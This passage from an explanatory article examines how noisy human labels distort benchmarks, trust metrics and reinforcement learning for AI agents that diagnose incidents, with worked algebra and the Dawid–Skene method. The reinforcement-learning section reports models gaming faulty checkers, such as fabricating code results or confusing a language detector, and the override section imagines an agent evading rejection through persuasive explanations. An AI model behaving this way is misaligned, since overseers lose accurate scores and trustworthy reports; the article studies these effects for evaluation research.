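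Practice may also improve agreement. Before the main round of LongRCA Bench, the same students labeled 100 other runs, and pairs of readers agreed on the root-cause step only 24.7% of the time. In the main round, they agreed 40.3% of the time. The definition of the root cause stayed the same, so the students may have become better at searching long logs, although the second set of runs could also have been easier.

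People probably agree more when they sort failures into broader categories. *Verifying the Verifiers* uses only two, agent fault and task defect. The best automated judge, a language model that could run code and tests, reached a kappa of 0.833 in choosing between them, described in the paper as near-human agreement. Weaker models too often attributed failures to the task and generated plausible but unfounded defenses of the agent.

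### What the annotators were told to look for

The teams behind these benchmarks also gave their annotators different instructions. Who&When formally defines the target as the earliest decisive error, the first step whose correction would have made the run succeed. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the working guidelines, which instead tell annotators to pick the agent that made the most serious mistake and then that agent's first mistake. The earliest decisive error could belong to another agent whose mistake looked smaller. The guidelines also allow for "some subjectivity" and tell annotators to choose an agent even if none made an obvious mistake.

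TraceElephant and LongRCA Bench differ on whom to blame when one agent fails to catch another's error. Suppose an agent invents a fact at step 10 and a verifier lets it through at step 12. TraceElephant's annotators look for the point at which failure became inevitable, so they blame the verifier, which could still have saved the run. LongRCA's annotators blame the first agent because they look for the step that introduced the error, and they can mention the verifier only in their comments. The two benchmarks would therefore contradict each other on this run even if each group of annotators agreed perfectly among themselves.

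A company that hires annotators for its own agents has to make the same choice, which will affect the verifier's fault rate far more than careless annotation will.

### A second reading of Who&When

Ma and colleagues suspected that language models scored so badly on Who&When because of its labels. They reread 29 of its runs and judged the label uncertain in 14. They give three reasons for the uncertainty, and more than one applies to some runs.

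In nine runs, the agents made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. In one of these runs, they had to find a particular web page. They tried scrolling, then a calendar, then scrolling again, and finally guessed at the page's address. The labeled step is in the first attempt.

In five runs, two agents shared the mistake. During the calendar attempt, the agent in charge told the browsing agent to click a control that did not exist. The browsing agent could have reported this but clicked something unrelated.

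In seven runs, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labeled step. Some of these labels may have come from the instruction to name someone even when nobody had made an obvious mistake.

The first reason is weaker than the other two because the rule of taking the earliest decisive error still picks out one step, at least in principle, when a run contains several attempts. Ma and colleagues' notes on the individual runs show that five of the 14 are uncertain only because of multiple attempts. Setting those aside leaves nine of the 29 labels in doubt. But the rule doesn't always support the existing label. In one of the five, the labeled error is faulty code at step 51, while the notes list a possible earlier one at step 24, where an agent failed to unzip a file as instructed.

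Ma and colleagues then compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 on both groups of runs. Each model read every log three times. The last row of the table combines the two groups.

| Runs | GPT-4o names the labeled step | GPT-5 names the labeled step |
|---|---|---|
| 14 with uncertain labels | 24% | 7% |
| 15 with more certain labels | 44% | 53% |
| All 29 | 34% | 31% |

GPT-4o comes out ahead on the full set, but GPT-5 does better where the labels are more trustworthy. Someone choosing between the two models from the overall score would have picked the one that did worse on the reliable labels. (A sentence in the paper's appendix says that models agreed more with the uncertain labels. It looks like a slip, since these figures show the opposite.)

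The samples are small, however. With three readings per run, GPT-5 leads by 24 matches to 20, out of 45, on the more certain labels. Different results on two runs could erase that lead. The gap on the uncertain labels is larger, at ten matches to three out of 42, but the three readings of each log are not independent.

Part of the drop in accuracy could also come from the uncertain runs themselves, which may be harder to diagnose whatever their labels. Most of them contain several attempts, so there are many plausible places to look. Of the 15 other runs, five have a label at a step where a content filter blocked a request to the language model, which leaves an error in the log that is probably easy to spot.

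Ma and colleagues began to doubt some of the labels after comparing them with the models' answers. If those answers influenced which labels they doubted, the models' low accuracy on the doubtful labels would partly result from how those labels were picked out. Their paper also introduces a debugging method that repairs a suspected step and reruns the agents, which is more appealing if human labels are unreliable. Their notes on individual runs may still be right, and anyone with the logs can check them. But the split by certainty is better evidence that labels can matter than of how much they matter.

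### Why the leader can stay the same

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the choice of reader matters for LongRCA Bench. For each of the 294 runs with more than one reader, they picked one reader's label at random, then scored the answers of six automated methods against the picked labels. They repeated this 10,000 times. Their own method, RCTA, named the right step most often in every draw. When they also accepted answers up to five steps away, it still led in 99.68% of draws.

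This is compatible with the reversal in Who&When. Ma and colleagues compared two models of similar accuracy on different sets of runs, while Zhang and colleagues kept the runs and changed the labels. RCTA also had a comfortable lead, averaging 5.9 percentage points over the next best method. The order below RCTA was less stable, and with the five-step allowance, all six methods kept their places in only 72% of draws.

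A ranking can survive a lot of bad labels because they often lower every method's score. Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong. If a method matches the correct labels at a rate a and the wrong ones at a rate b, its score is

score = (1 − e) × a + e × b

Suppose 40% of all labels are wrong and two methods never match a wrong label. If one matches 60% of the correct labels, it scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. If the other matches 40% of them, it scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%. The better method still scores higher, but neither score measures how often the method finds the true cause.

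The ranking can change when one method makes the same mistakes as the annotators. If the weaker method matches 40% of the wrong labels and the stronger one matches 5%, the weaker one scores higher, 40% to 38%.

The size of a score is hard to interpret even when the ranking holds. On average, RCTA chose the same step as a randomly chosen human reader in 23.5% of runs, while two human readers chose the same step in only about 40%. Measured against that 40% rather than 100%, RCTA is still clearly worse than a student given half an hour, but by much less than its raw score suggests.

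The 10,000 draws also leave important things unchanged, including the methods' answers, because each method gave only one answer per run. On a separate set of 30 runs, RCTA analyzed every log three times and scored 26.7%, 30.0% and 43.3%. Any two attempts named the same step only 50% to 57% of the time, so RCTA was not much more consistent with itself than the students were with each other.

The labels also depend on the rules the readers followed, which were the same for every reader. Under these rules, if one agent gives a faulty instruction and another carries it out, readers blame the instruction. RCTA has a stage built around these rules, which looks up the earlier instructions for each suspicious step. In an exploratory breakdown of 80 runs, removing this stage cut RCTA's accuracy from 51.2% to 24.4% when the labeled step was an instruction and made no difference when it was not. Labels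 that followed TraceElephant's rules might favor a different method.

The readers also all used the same summaries, written by a language model, to find their way around the long logs. The summaries described what happened without suggesting a cause, but they could still have led everyone to focus on the same wrong steps, and the draws would not show that.

### From several answers to one

Benchmarks usually give one answer per run, even if their annotators initially disagreed. For LongRCA Bench, the team kept the labels on which readers matched exactly, and two experts settled the rest by reviewing the logs and the readers' written reasons. A final check of 1,200 runs, including those that only one student had labeled, removed 60 because of unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak evidence.

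The 60 discarded runs are only 5% of the 1,200, while readers disagreed about the step in 60% of pairs. The experts must therefore have settled most disputes by choosing an answer. If the doubly read runs are typical, a second reader would have disputed the step in about 716 of the 1,200 runs. Even if all 60 discarded runs were among these, about 656 disputed runs would remain, making up 58% of the published benchmark. The published record for each run gives one role, one step and one explanation, so users can't tell which labels began as disputes.

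The experts may well have improved the labels, since they had more information than either reader and could have caught clear errors. Still, Zhang and colleagues say that neither the agreement figures nor the 10,000 draws measure how accurate the final labels are. All six methods scored slightly lower against the final labels than on average against the individual readers, so settling disputes did not make the benchmark easier. One possible reason for the lower scores is that the experts more often preferred the less obvious step.

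TraceElephant's three annotators discussed the uncertain runs until they all agreed, so Chen and colleagues correctly describe every final label as unanimous. The hospital studies suggest, however, that another three annotators might have agreed on different labels. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), two annotators followed a similar procedure for the related task of classifying language model failures. They discussed their definitions after a first round, and in the next round agreed on 88.2% of cases for one classification and 83.3% for another. The paper's main results use only the labels from after the discussion.

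A majority vote can also hide disagreement. *ReCast* (2026) had three language models from different companies each identify the step that caused the failure in 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766 runs (51%). On another 346, two of the three agreed, and their answer became the label. People reviewed the remaining 384. A method that gives the outvoted model's answer is scored as wrong, just as if none of the three had chosen that step.

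Later researchers reuse these single answers. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Who Broke the System?* that annotators often agree poorly about such failures, yet they score their own method against Who&When's labels, which give one answer per run. MP-Bench is an exception because it accepts several plausible steps as answers.

Dropping ambiguous runs changes which failures the score covers. Suppose 30% of an agent's failures are ambiguous, and a diagnostic tool finds the cause of 50% of the clear failures and 20% of the ambiguous ones. The tool is right on 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 41% of all failures, but its score would be 50% on a benchmark that leaves out the ambiguous runs. The researchers have a good reason to leave them out, since they can't mark an answer without a label they trust, but a company that buys the tool will still have to use it on ambiguous failures.

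## What wrong labels do to trust metrics

A benchmark that keeps its ambiguous failures will mark some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. Simple algebra shows how much this changes each trust metric. As before, figures without a named source are invented.

### Accuracy

Suppose an agent diagnoses many incidents and a share a of its diagnoses are right. A grader compares them with the reviewers' labels, and in doing so marks a share α of the right diagnoses wrong and a share β of the wrong diagnoses right. The observed score is

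s = a(1 − α) + (1 − a)β

The first term counts the right diagnoses that the grader accepts, and the second counts the wrong ones that it accepts. If a = 0.90, α = 0.20 and β = 0.05, then s = 0.72 + 0.005 = 0.725, so an agent that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 72.5% of the time.

α can reach 0.20 even when reviewers are careful. The outage at the online shop had four real causes, so an agent that correctly named the missing review would lose the point if the reviewers had written down the broad permissions. β tends to be small when there are many possible causes, because a wrong diagnosis earns a point only if it happens to match the label. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether an agent was at fault, a wrong answer matches every wrong label. If a share e of such labels is wrong at random, α and β both equal e.

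The score also has a ceiling. A perfect agent (a = 1) scores 1 − α, which is 80% here. A company that requires 90% before an agent may act without approval would never approve even a perfect agent. Testing on more incidents wouldn't help. The company could lower its threshold to 72.5%, the score of an agent with a true accuracy of 90%, but it can't work out that figure without knowing α and β.

Wrong labels can also raise a score. Since s − a = β − a(α + β), the score is too high for any agent whose accuracy is below β/(α + β) and too low for any agent above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result for language models that grade other models. In its example, the judge rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones, so the break-even accuracy is 0.30/0.40 = 75%. An agent that was right 40% of the time would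 score 54%, and a perfect one would score 90%. With α = 0.20 and β = 0.05, the break-even accuracy is 20%, so any agent worth considering gets too low a score.

### Comparing two agents

If the grader's error rates are the same for two agents, subtracting one score from the other gives

s₁ − s₂ = (1 − α − β)(a₁ − a₂)

With α = 0.20 and β = 0.05, agents that are right 90% and 80% of the time score 72.5% and 65%, so the gap between them shrinks to three-quarters of its true size. The better agent still scores higher, as it will whenever α + β is below 1, meaning the grader is more likely to accept a right diagnosis than a wrong one. But a company needs more data to establish the smaller gap with the same confidence. If it tests the agents on separate sets of incidents, it needs about three times as many, partly because scores nearer to 50% vary more by chance.

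The agents' ranking can change if the labels' error rates differ between agents. Suppose the reviewers tend to name a configuration error as the cause, both when it was one of several real causes and when there was no configuration error. Agent A often names another real cause and gets no credit for it. Agent B looks for configuration errors first, so its right answers usually match the label, and some of its wrong ones do too.

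| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Right diagnoses marked wrong (α) | 25% | 5% |
| Wrong diagnoses marked right (β) | 5% | 25% |
| Score | 68% | 81% |

Agent A's score is 22 points too low and agent B's is one point too high, so A appears to trail by 13 points when it actually leads by 10. A similar effect may explain the reversal in Who&When, where GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-5 until the doubtful labels were excluded.

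In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) simulated a classifier that is right 80% of the time and scored it against reference labels that are 90% correct. Its apparent accuracy was 74% when its errors were independent of the label errors, and 90% when the labels were wrong only in cases the classifier also got wrong. Foody also tested a classifier that was no better than chance against labels with 30% shared errors. It scored as high as 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

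It is less clear how often this spoils a real comparison. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports a simulation of two medical tests scored against the same imperfect reference. The estimated difference between the tests was often close to the true one. It was strongly biased only when one test's errors closely tracked the reference's errors and the other test's didn't. The same could happen when comparing an agent trained on a company's old postmortems with one that has never seen them.

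Automated graders treat models differently. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two language models grade answers to biology questions and estimated 1 − α − β for each model graded. For one judge it was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. For the other it was 0.18 and 0.53. On mathematics questions the differences were small enough to be chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes judges that overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A company that grades its diagnostic agent with a model from the same family will probably get an inflated score.

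A scorer that is accurate overall can still distort comparisons. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) asked six models about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, and used an automatic scorer to count unsupported claims in their answers. Overall, the scorer agreed well with a separate language model used as the reference (F1, which reflects both missed and false detections, was 0.916). But its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on how the question was worded. According to the scorer, a follow-up that expressed certainty raised unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points over a neutral one. According to the reference, the rise was 2.3 points, too small to rule out no effect. These two estimates are more informative than the extreme false-alarm rates, which come from only 38 and 21 answers, though no human checked the reference. In two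 other comparisons, the scorer and the reference agreed on the direction of the effect.

Reviewers can also adopt an agent's errors if they read its diagnosis before writing their own. If they copy the diagnosis in 30% of incidents and otherwise judge as before, a score of s becomes 0.3 + 0.7s. With the original error rates, the score of an agent that is right 90% of the time rises from 72.5% to 81%, while that of an agent that is right 60% of the time rises from 50% to 65%, so the weaker agent gains more. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* makes a useful distinction for dental X-rays, where experts often label the same image that the model reads. Their labels support the claim that the model agrees with experts, but not the claim that it detects the disease.

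### Confidence

The same formula applies to an agent's stated confidence. If an agent is honest and gives a diagnosis a probability p of being right, the diagnosis matches the label with probability

q = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β

With α = 0.20 and β = 0.05, the diagnoses the agent gives with 90% confidence match the labels 72.5% of the time. The agent is perfectly calibrated but looks overconfident by 17.5 points. The next table shows the effect of flipping a random 20% of yes-or-no verdicts, which makes α and β both 0.20.

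| Honest confidence | Share that match the labels | How the agent looks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | Underconfident by 16 points |
| 50% | 50% | Calibrated |
| 70% | 62% | Overconfident by 8 points |
| 90% | 74% | Overconfident by 16 points |
| 100% | 80% | Overconfident by 20 points |

Once an agent's confidence is above 50%, the apparent error grows as confidence rises. This is inconvenient because companies most want to let an agent act alone when its confidence is very high.

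The Brier score doesn't solve the problem, because it rewards an agent for predicting the label rather than the truth. An agent that is 90% sure would get its best expected score by reporting 74%.

| Stated confidence | Expected Brier score against the labels | Expected Brier score against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.218 | 0.090 |
| 74% | 0.192 | 0.116 |

Lower is better, so a different answer scores best in each column. An engineer deciding whether to undo a change needs to know how likely it is that the change caused the outage. Reporting 74% is also honest in a sense, but as a forecast of what the reviewers will say.

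Weather forecasters face the same difficulty because their instruments and records contain errors. Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, explain that on average no forecast can beat one that matches the distribution of the recorded observations, even if the true weather was distributed differently. Scoring can therefore rank forecasts in the wrong order. Researchers still have to deal with this problem. For example, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) uses scores that allow for errors in the observations. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show that honest reporting is again the best strategy if the scorer knows the error rates and adjusts for them.

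A company that sees an overconfident agent may try to recalibrate it, which means adjusting its stated confidence to fit the labels. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, tested three standard recalibration methods on four data sets with simulated annotators who made mistakes. In 11 of the 12 combinations, recalibration made the predictions worse calibrated against the correct labels. In one case the average calibration error rose from 6.4 to 15.3 points. They also tested labels that people had given to photographs, and recalibration cut the error from 2.8 to 0.45 points measured against those labels but increased it measured against the reference labels. Adding more cases does not generally remove this bias, and neither does taking a majority vote.

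### Fault rates

Even random labeling errors inflate a low fault rate. In one of Foody's simulations, 1% of cases are truly positive and the reference labels are wrong 18% of the time. As a result, 18.6% of cases are labeled positive (0.01 × 0.82 + 0.99 × 0.18), more than 18 times the true rate.

Outcome bias adds errors that depend on where the agent works. Suppose two agents make only sound decisions. One works on live databases, where 10% of its decisions end badly anyway, and the other works on test systems, where 2% do. Reviewers wrongly fault a sound decision 40% of the time after a bad outcome and 5% of the time after a good one. (This is not an extreme assumption. The gap was even wider when Dutch physicians judged good care in written cases.) If b is the share of decisions that end badly,

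fault rate = 0.40b + 0.05(1 − b)

| | Agent on live databases | Agent on test systems |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that end badly | 10% | 2% |
| Fault rate if people review every decision | 8.5% | 5.7% |
| Fault rate if they review only bad outcomes | 4.0% | 0.8% |

Both agents have a true fault rate of zero. When people review everything, the agent on live databases looks about one and a half times as bad as the other. Reviewing only what went wrong, which is the usual practice, lowers both rates but makes that agent look five times as bad. The gap widens because this practice removes the false accusations after good outcomes, which affected both agents almost equally.

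If the company divides by reviewed decisions rather than all decisions, both agents have a fault rate of 40%. That is a fair comparison, but someone who reads 40% as the share of all decisions that are unsound will think both agents are terrible.

A careless agent can also do well under such a system. Suppose a third agent works on test systems and 20% of its decisions are unsound. Its unsound decisions end badly 5% of the time and its sound ones 2% of the time. After a bad outcome, reviewers fault 90% of the unsound decisions and 40% of the sound ones. If they review only bad outcomes, its fault rate is

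0.20 × 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.02 × 0.40 ≈ 1.5%

This is less than half the rate of the agent on live databases, which did nothing wrong. Anyone using these figures to decide which agent should have more freedom would choose the careless one.

### Cases that nobody checks

Doctors have studied this kind of gap for decades as verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces that work to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes and connects it to selective labels, the machine learning term for data in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees.

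Suppose an agent screens 1,000 alarms, of which 100 are real incidents. It flags 80 of the real incidents and 90 of the false alarms. Engineers look into everything it flags but only one in ten of the alarms it dismisses, so they find two of the 20 incidents it missed.

| | All 1,000 alarms | Alarms that engineers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Real incidents that the agent flagged | 80 of 100 (80%) | 80 of 82 (98%) |
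| False alarms that the agent dismissed | 810 of 900 (90%) | 81 of 171 (47%) |

The agent wrongly appears to miss almost no incidents and to raise far too many false alarms. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes the same two distortions in medical screening. The engineers could correct for this by counting each dismissed alarm they checked as ten, but the corrected figure for missed incidents would depend on just two cases.

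Human approval creates another gap, because when an engineer rejects a proposed change, nobody finds out whether it would have worked. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on the remaining outcomes has learned only about cases a human had already selected, so it answers a narrower question than the one people meant to ask. The same applies to evaluation. Suppose 70% of an agent's proposals are sound, and engineers reject two-thirds of the unsound ones and a tenth of the sound ones. Of every 100 proposals, they approve 63 sound and 10 unsound ones, so 86% of the approved changes are sound. If the company takes the 86% as proof that approval is no longer needed and removes it, the share of sound changes going ahead will fall to 70%.

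One partial answer is to ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients, because treatment decisions determine whose recovery can be observed. It evaluates patients whose outcomes are certain separately from those with only experts' guesses. An engineer's guess about a change that never ran would also be a judgment, and another engineer might dispute it.

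### Override rates

The override rate seems to avoid these problems because it needs no incident review. Fox, in *Your AI Agent Is Available, Fast, and Making Terrible Decisions*, proposes tracking it the way companies track a service's uptime, with a target such as at most 5% of decisions overridden in 30 days. Fox argues that reference labels are unnecessary because a person who overrides an AI system is usually right.

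But an override is itself a label. If engineers check every proposal, the override rate is 1 − s, where s is the share of proposals they accept. They wrongly reject a share α of the sound proposals and wrongly accept a share β of the unsound ones. Even if every override were justified, the override rate alone would not reveal β. Suppose engineers reject 2% of sound proposals from either of two agents. The first agent is right 90% of the time, and they catch half of its mistakes. The second is right 80% of the time but writes more persuasive explanations, and they catch only 15% of its mistakes. The override rate is then 6.8% for the first agent and 4.6% for the second, so the less accurate agent is overridden less often.

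First agent: 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 6.8%

Second agent: 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 4.6%

Only the worse agent meets the 5% target. The better agent could meet it too if its engineers got busier, reviewed only 60% of its proposals and approved the rest without checking them. Its rate would then fall to 4.1% without any change in the agent.

Fox acknowledges that unreviewed decisions are a blind spot and adds a second metric, the share of high-confidence decisions that people later reverse. This is a useful check on whether an agent's confidence is justified, but it has the same blind spot. It also counts only reversals, and people are probably least likely to review the decisions an agent was sure about.

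Override rates are less exposed to outcome bias than incident reviews, but this advantage shrinks as the waiting period gets longer. Fox suggests waiting 24 hours for overrides of a code-review agent and up to a week for a content moderator. Within a week, some decisions will have caused visible trouble, and reversing one after that is more like an incident finding than a second opinion.

### What an agent learns from wrong labels

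Companies can also use reviewers' verdicts to train an agent. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a checker marks each attempt, and training makes the attempts with good marks more likely. The experiments so far mostly use arithmetic or programming tasks with automatic checkers, so they give only indirect evidence about training on incident reviews.

Random errors do surprisingly little harm. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show in a simplified mathematical model that the quantity 1 − α − β, which shrinks the gap between two agents' scores, also sets the direction of learning. Errors slow learning without changing the final result if this quantity is positive, but the trained model gets worse if it is negative. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best average reward on programming tests was 0.892 when the checker made 5% errors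 of each kind and 0.869 at 30%. But Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, mention a model that collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were flipped, though the theory predicts only slower learning.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. The clearest evidence comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on sums and built specific faults into the checker. One checker accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word but still did the arithmetic, and its accuracy leveled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Another accepted any answer that contained "python". The model learned to write what looked like code and make up the result, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

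Errors that leaned one way were especially damaging. Learning stalled when a checker accepted answers slightly above or below the correct sum. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side, it let through fewer wrong answers at the start, but the model ended up worse. Reviewers who consistently prefer one kind of cause could have a similar effect, even if they make few mistakes overall.

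Suppose software bugs cause 70% of a group of similar incidents and configuration errors cause the other 30%. The reviewers always recognize configuration errors but also write "configuration error" for half of the bugs, so 65% of their labels are right. An agent that can't tell the incidents apart earns a point 35% of the time by answering "bug" and 65% of the time by answering "configuration error". Training will push it toward answering "configuration error", which is wrong in 70% of these incidents.

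Wrongly rejecting correct answers did less harm in the experiments, provided the model could find another correct answer that the checker accepted. When Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer in English, one model learned to reply in Chinese, and another added repeated words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. Similarly, an agent trained by reviewers who dislike one kind of finding might learn to name another real cause. Its diagnoses would still be correct, but engineers would stop hearing about the causes the reviewers dislike.

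Training on wrong labels can also change an agent's confidence. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a model trained on correct labels was overconfident by 6.6 points on average. With 20% of the labels flipped at random, it was underconfident by 12.3 points, much as the Brier calculation suggests. Part of the shift may come from a later step that adjusted the model's confidence using equally faulty data, and each noise level was run only once. With 10% flipped, the usual measure of calibration error hardly changed (6.4 points against 7.0), because the model had gone from overconfident to slightly underconfident and the measure ignores direction.

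An agent trained on its reviewers' verdicts may come to resemble agent B, whose mistakes match theirs, and a test against the same reviewers would then show an improvement. When Egashira and colleagues trained a model with the checker that accepted near misses, the checker was passing nearly every wrong answer by about the fiftieth training step, while the model's true accuracy stalled. They could see this only because they also had a correct checker. Using the correct checker in one training step out of ten restored most of the stalled learning, but they had to use it in every second step to prevent the collapse.

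## Estimating the truth from reviewers who disagree

Few companies have a correct checker for their incident reviews, but many could ask several people to review each incident. Statisticians have long had methods for estimating the right answers from how the reviewers disagree. These methods can often identify which reviewers to trust without any answers being known in advance, but they can't detect an error that all the reviewers share.

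### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

A majority vote counts every reviewer equally, even if one is careful and another blames the agent for nearly everything. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed estimating the answers and the reviewers' error rates together. Their example was anesthetists assessing patients' fitness for surgery. The survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls the move from majority voting to such models a milestone.

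Anyone who knew the true answers could count each reviewer's errors, and anyone who knew the error rates could weigh the verdicts properly. The algorithm starts with neither and alternates between the two:

1. Guess the true answer for each incident, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and count how often each reviewer gave each verdict. This gives an error table for each reviewer.
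3. Use the error tables to recalculate how probable each answer is for each incident.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each incident in proportion to these probabilities, until the numbers settle.

Suppose three reviewers judge whether an agent was at fault in eight incidents.

| Incidents | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | At fault | At fault | At fault | At fault |
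| 4 | Not at fault | At fault | At fault | At fault |
| 5, 6 | Not at fault | At fault | Not at fault | Not at fault |
| 7, 8 | Not at fault | Not at fault | At fault | Not at fault |

The majority finds the agent at fault in incidents 1 to 4. If that is right, the reviewers have these error tables:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blames the agent when it was at fault | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
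| Blames the agent when it was not | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

For incident 4, the algorithm multiplies the share of incidents with each answer by the chance that each reviewer would have given the verdict they gave:

At fault: 0.5 × 1/4 × 1 × 1 = 0.125

Not at fault: 0.5 × 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.125

B and C blame innocent agents so often that their two votes only balance A's one, so the probability of fault in incident 4 drops from 100% to 50%. The other seven incidents keep their labels. In the next round, incident 4 counts as half a fault, which improves A's record, and the probability falls to 26%, then 14%, and eventually to zero. The final estimates go against the majority on incident 4. They give A no errors, while B and C each blame the agent in three of the five incidents where it was not at fault.

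Eight incidents are far too few to justify this certainty. Many implementations add a small number to every count so that no error rate can be exactly 0 or 1.

The multiplication assumes that reviewers' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. *SkillAggregation* (2024) omits the first factor, the share of incidents with each answer, and so in effect treats both answers as equally common. When faults are rare, this makes a single accusation look far too reliable. In the earlier example, where 1% of incidents had faults, an accusation was correct only 14% of the time, and a second independent one would raise that to 72%.

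The algorithm also has to assume that reviewers are right more often than wrong. Otherwise, it could reverse every answer, swap the good reviewers with the bad ones, and fit the verdicts equally well. Starting from the majority vote normally rules this out. *SkillAggregation* rules it out by setting each reviewer's initial accuracy between 50% and 100%.

The model needs at least three reviewers when verdicts are yes-or-no. Three reviewers' verdicts can combine in eight ways, which gives seven independent proportions, just enough to estimate the model's seven unknowns (the fault rate and two error rates per reviewer). That leaves no spare proportions to test whether the reviewers' errors are independent. Two reviewers give only three proportions for five unknowns, so many solutions fit. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which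 had only two language models as raters, started the algorithm from 400 examples that people had labeled.

### Methods that rest on other assumptions

Most incident archives have only one label per incident, so nobody can compare reviewers' labels for the same incident. A noise-transition matrix instead describes labeling errors across the whole archive. Each entry gives the probability that an incident with a given true cause receives a given label. Suppose reviewers label half of all software bugs "configuration error" and never make the opposite mistake. If 35% of the labels are "bug", the true share is 0.35 / 0.5 = 70%. This method corrects the overall share but doesn't identify which labels are wrong, and it requires knowing the matrix. It also usually assumes that errors depend only on the true cause. Outcome bias violates this assumption, because a reviewer may label the same mistake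 differently when it does more damage.

Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang described in 2021, estimates the matrix using a model trained on the labels. The model makes each prediction without having trained on that incident. For each cause, the method averages the model's confidence in that cause over the incidents with that label. If an incident labeled "configuration error" gets a higher confidence for "bug" than incidents labeled "bug" do on average, the method counts it as a probable mislabeled bug. This works if the errors are scattered enough for the model to learn the correct pattern despite them. If reviewers call every incident of a certain kind a configuration error, the model will learn to do the same, and the method won't flag those labels.

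Another option is to keep the disagreement by labeling each incident with the share of reviewers who found fault, so Incident 4 would be labeled "67% at fault". This is simple, but it treats the share of votes as the probability that the answer is right, and the Dawid–Skene algorithm estimated a probability near zero from the same votes.

Stutz and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, separate two reasons why dermatologists may disagree about a skin condition: some of them are unreliable, or the photograph doesn't show enough to identify it. More opinions would help only with the first. Their method generates many sets of labels that fit the dermatologists' opinions and scores the classifier against each, which gives a range of accuracies. The range depends on how much the analyst trusts the dermatologists. They found that many cases were uncertain and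 that standard evaluation overstated performance. When an incident's logs are lost, as with an uninformative photograph, more opinions can't supply the missing information.

Some methods drop the assumption of a single true answer. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon et al., 2021) separates a person's slips from their settled opinion, the label they would give most often if asked repeatedly. It removes the estimated slips and scores the model against each person's settled opinion. For one detector of toxic comments, this lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.73, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5. The method is better suited to judging whether an agent took an acceptable risk than to identifying which command deleted a table.

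*LEARN2AGREE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) divides a model's average agreement with the annotators by the annotators' average agreement with each other. A ratio above 1 means the model agrees with the annotators more than they agree with each other. Models trained on majority votes scored 1.04 for body movements of people with chronic pain and 0.76 for bone X-rays. The X-ray result is worse than it looks because the formula first passes each agreement score (kappa) through a function that turns 0 into 0.50 and 1 into 0.73. Even a model that agreed with perfectly consistent annotators only by chance would therefore score 0.68.

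Surrogate scoring rules, the approach of Liu and Chen, correct an agent's score rather than the labels. As before, α is the share of right diagnoses marked wrong and β the share of wrong ones marked right. Let S(right) and S(wrong) be the Brier scores that the agent's stated confidence would earn if its diagnosis were truly right or truly wrong. The adjusted scores are

marked right: [(1 − β) × S(right) − α × S(wrong)] / (1 − α − β)

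marked wrong: [(1 − α) × S(wrong) − β × S(right)] / (1 − α − β)

For an honest agent that states 90% confidence, with α and β both 0.20, the adjusted score is −0.257 when its diagnosis matches the label and 1.077 when it doesn't. Its diagnoses match the labels 74% of the time, so its average is 0.74 × (−0.257) + 0.26 × 1.077 = 0.090, exactly what it would score against the truth. But the adjusted scores vary much more than scores against the truth would, so a company would need about six times as many incidents for an equally precise average. The correction also requires the error rates, and estimating them from the reviewers' agreement again means assuming that errors are independent.

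### Recovering labels and ranking agents

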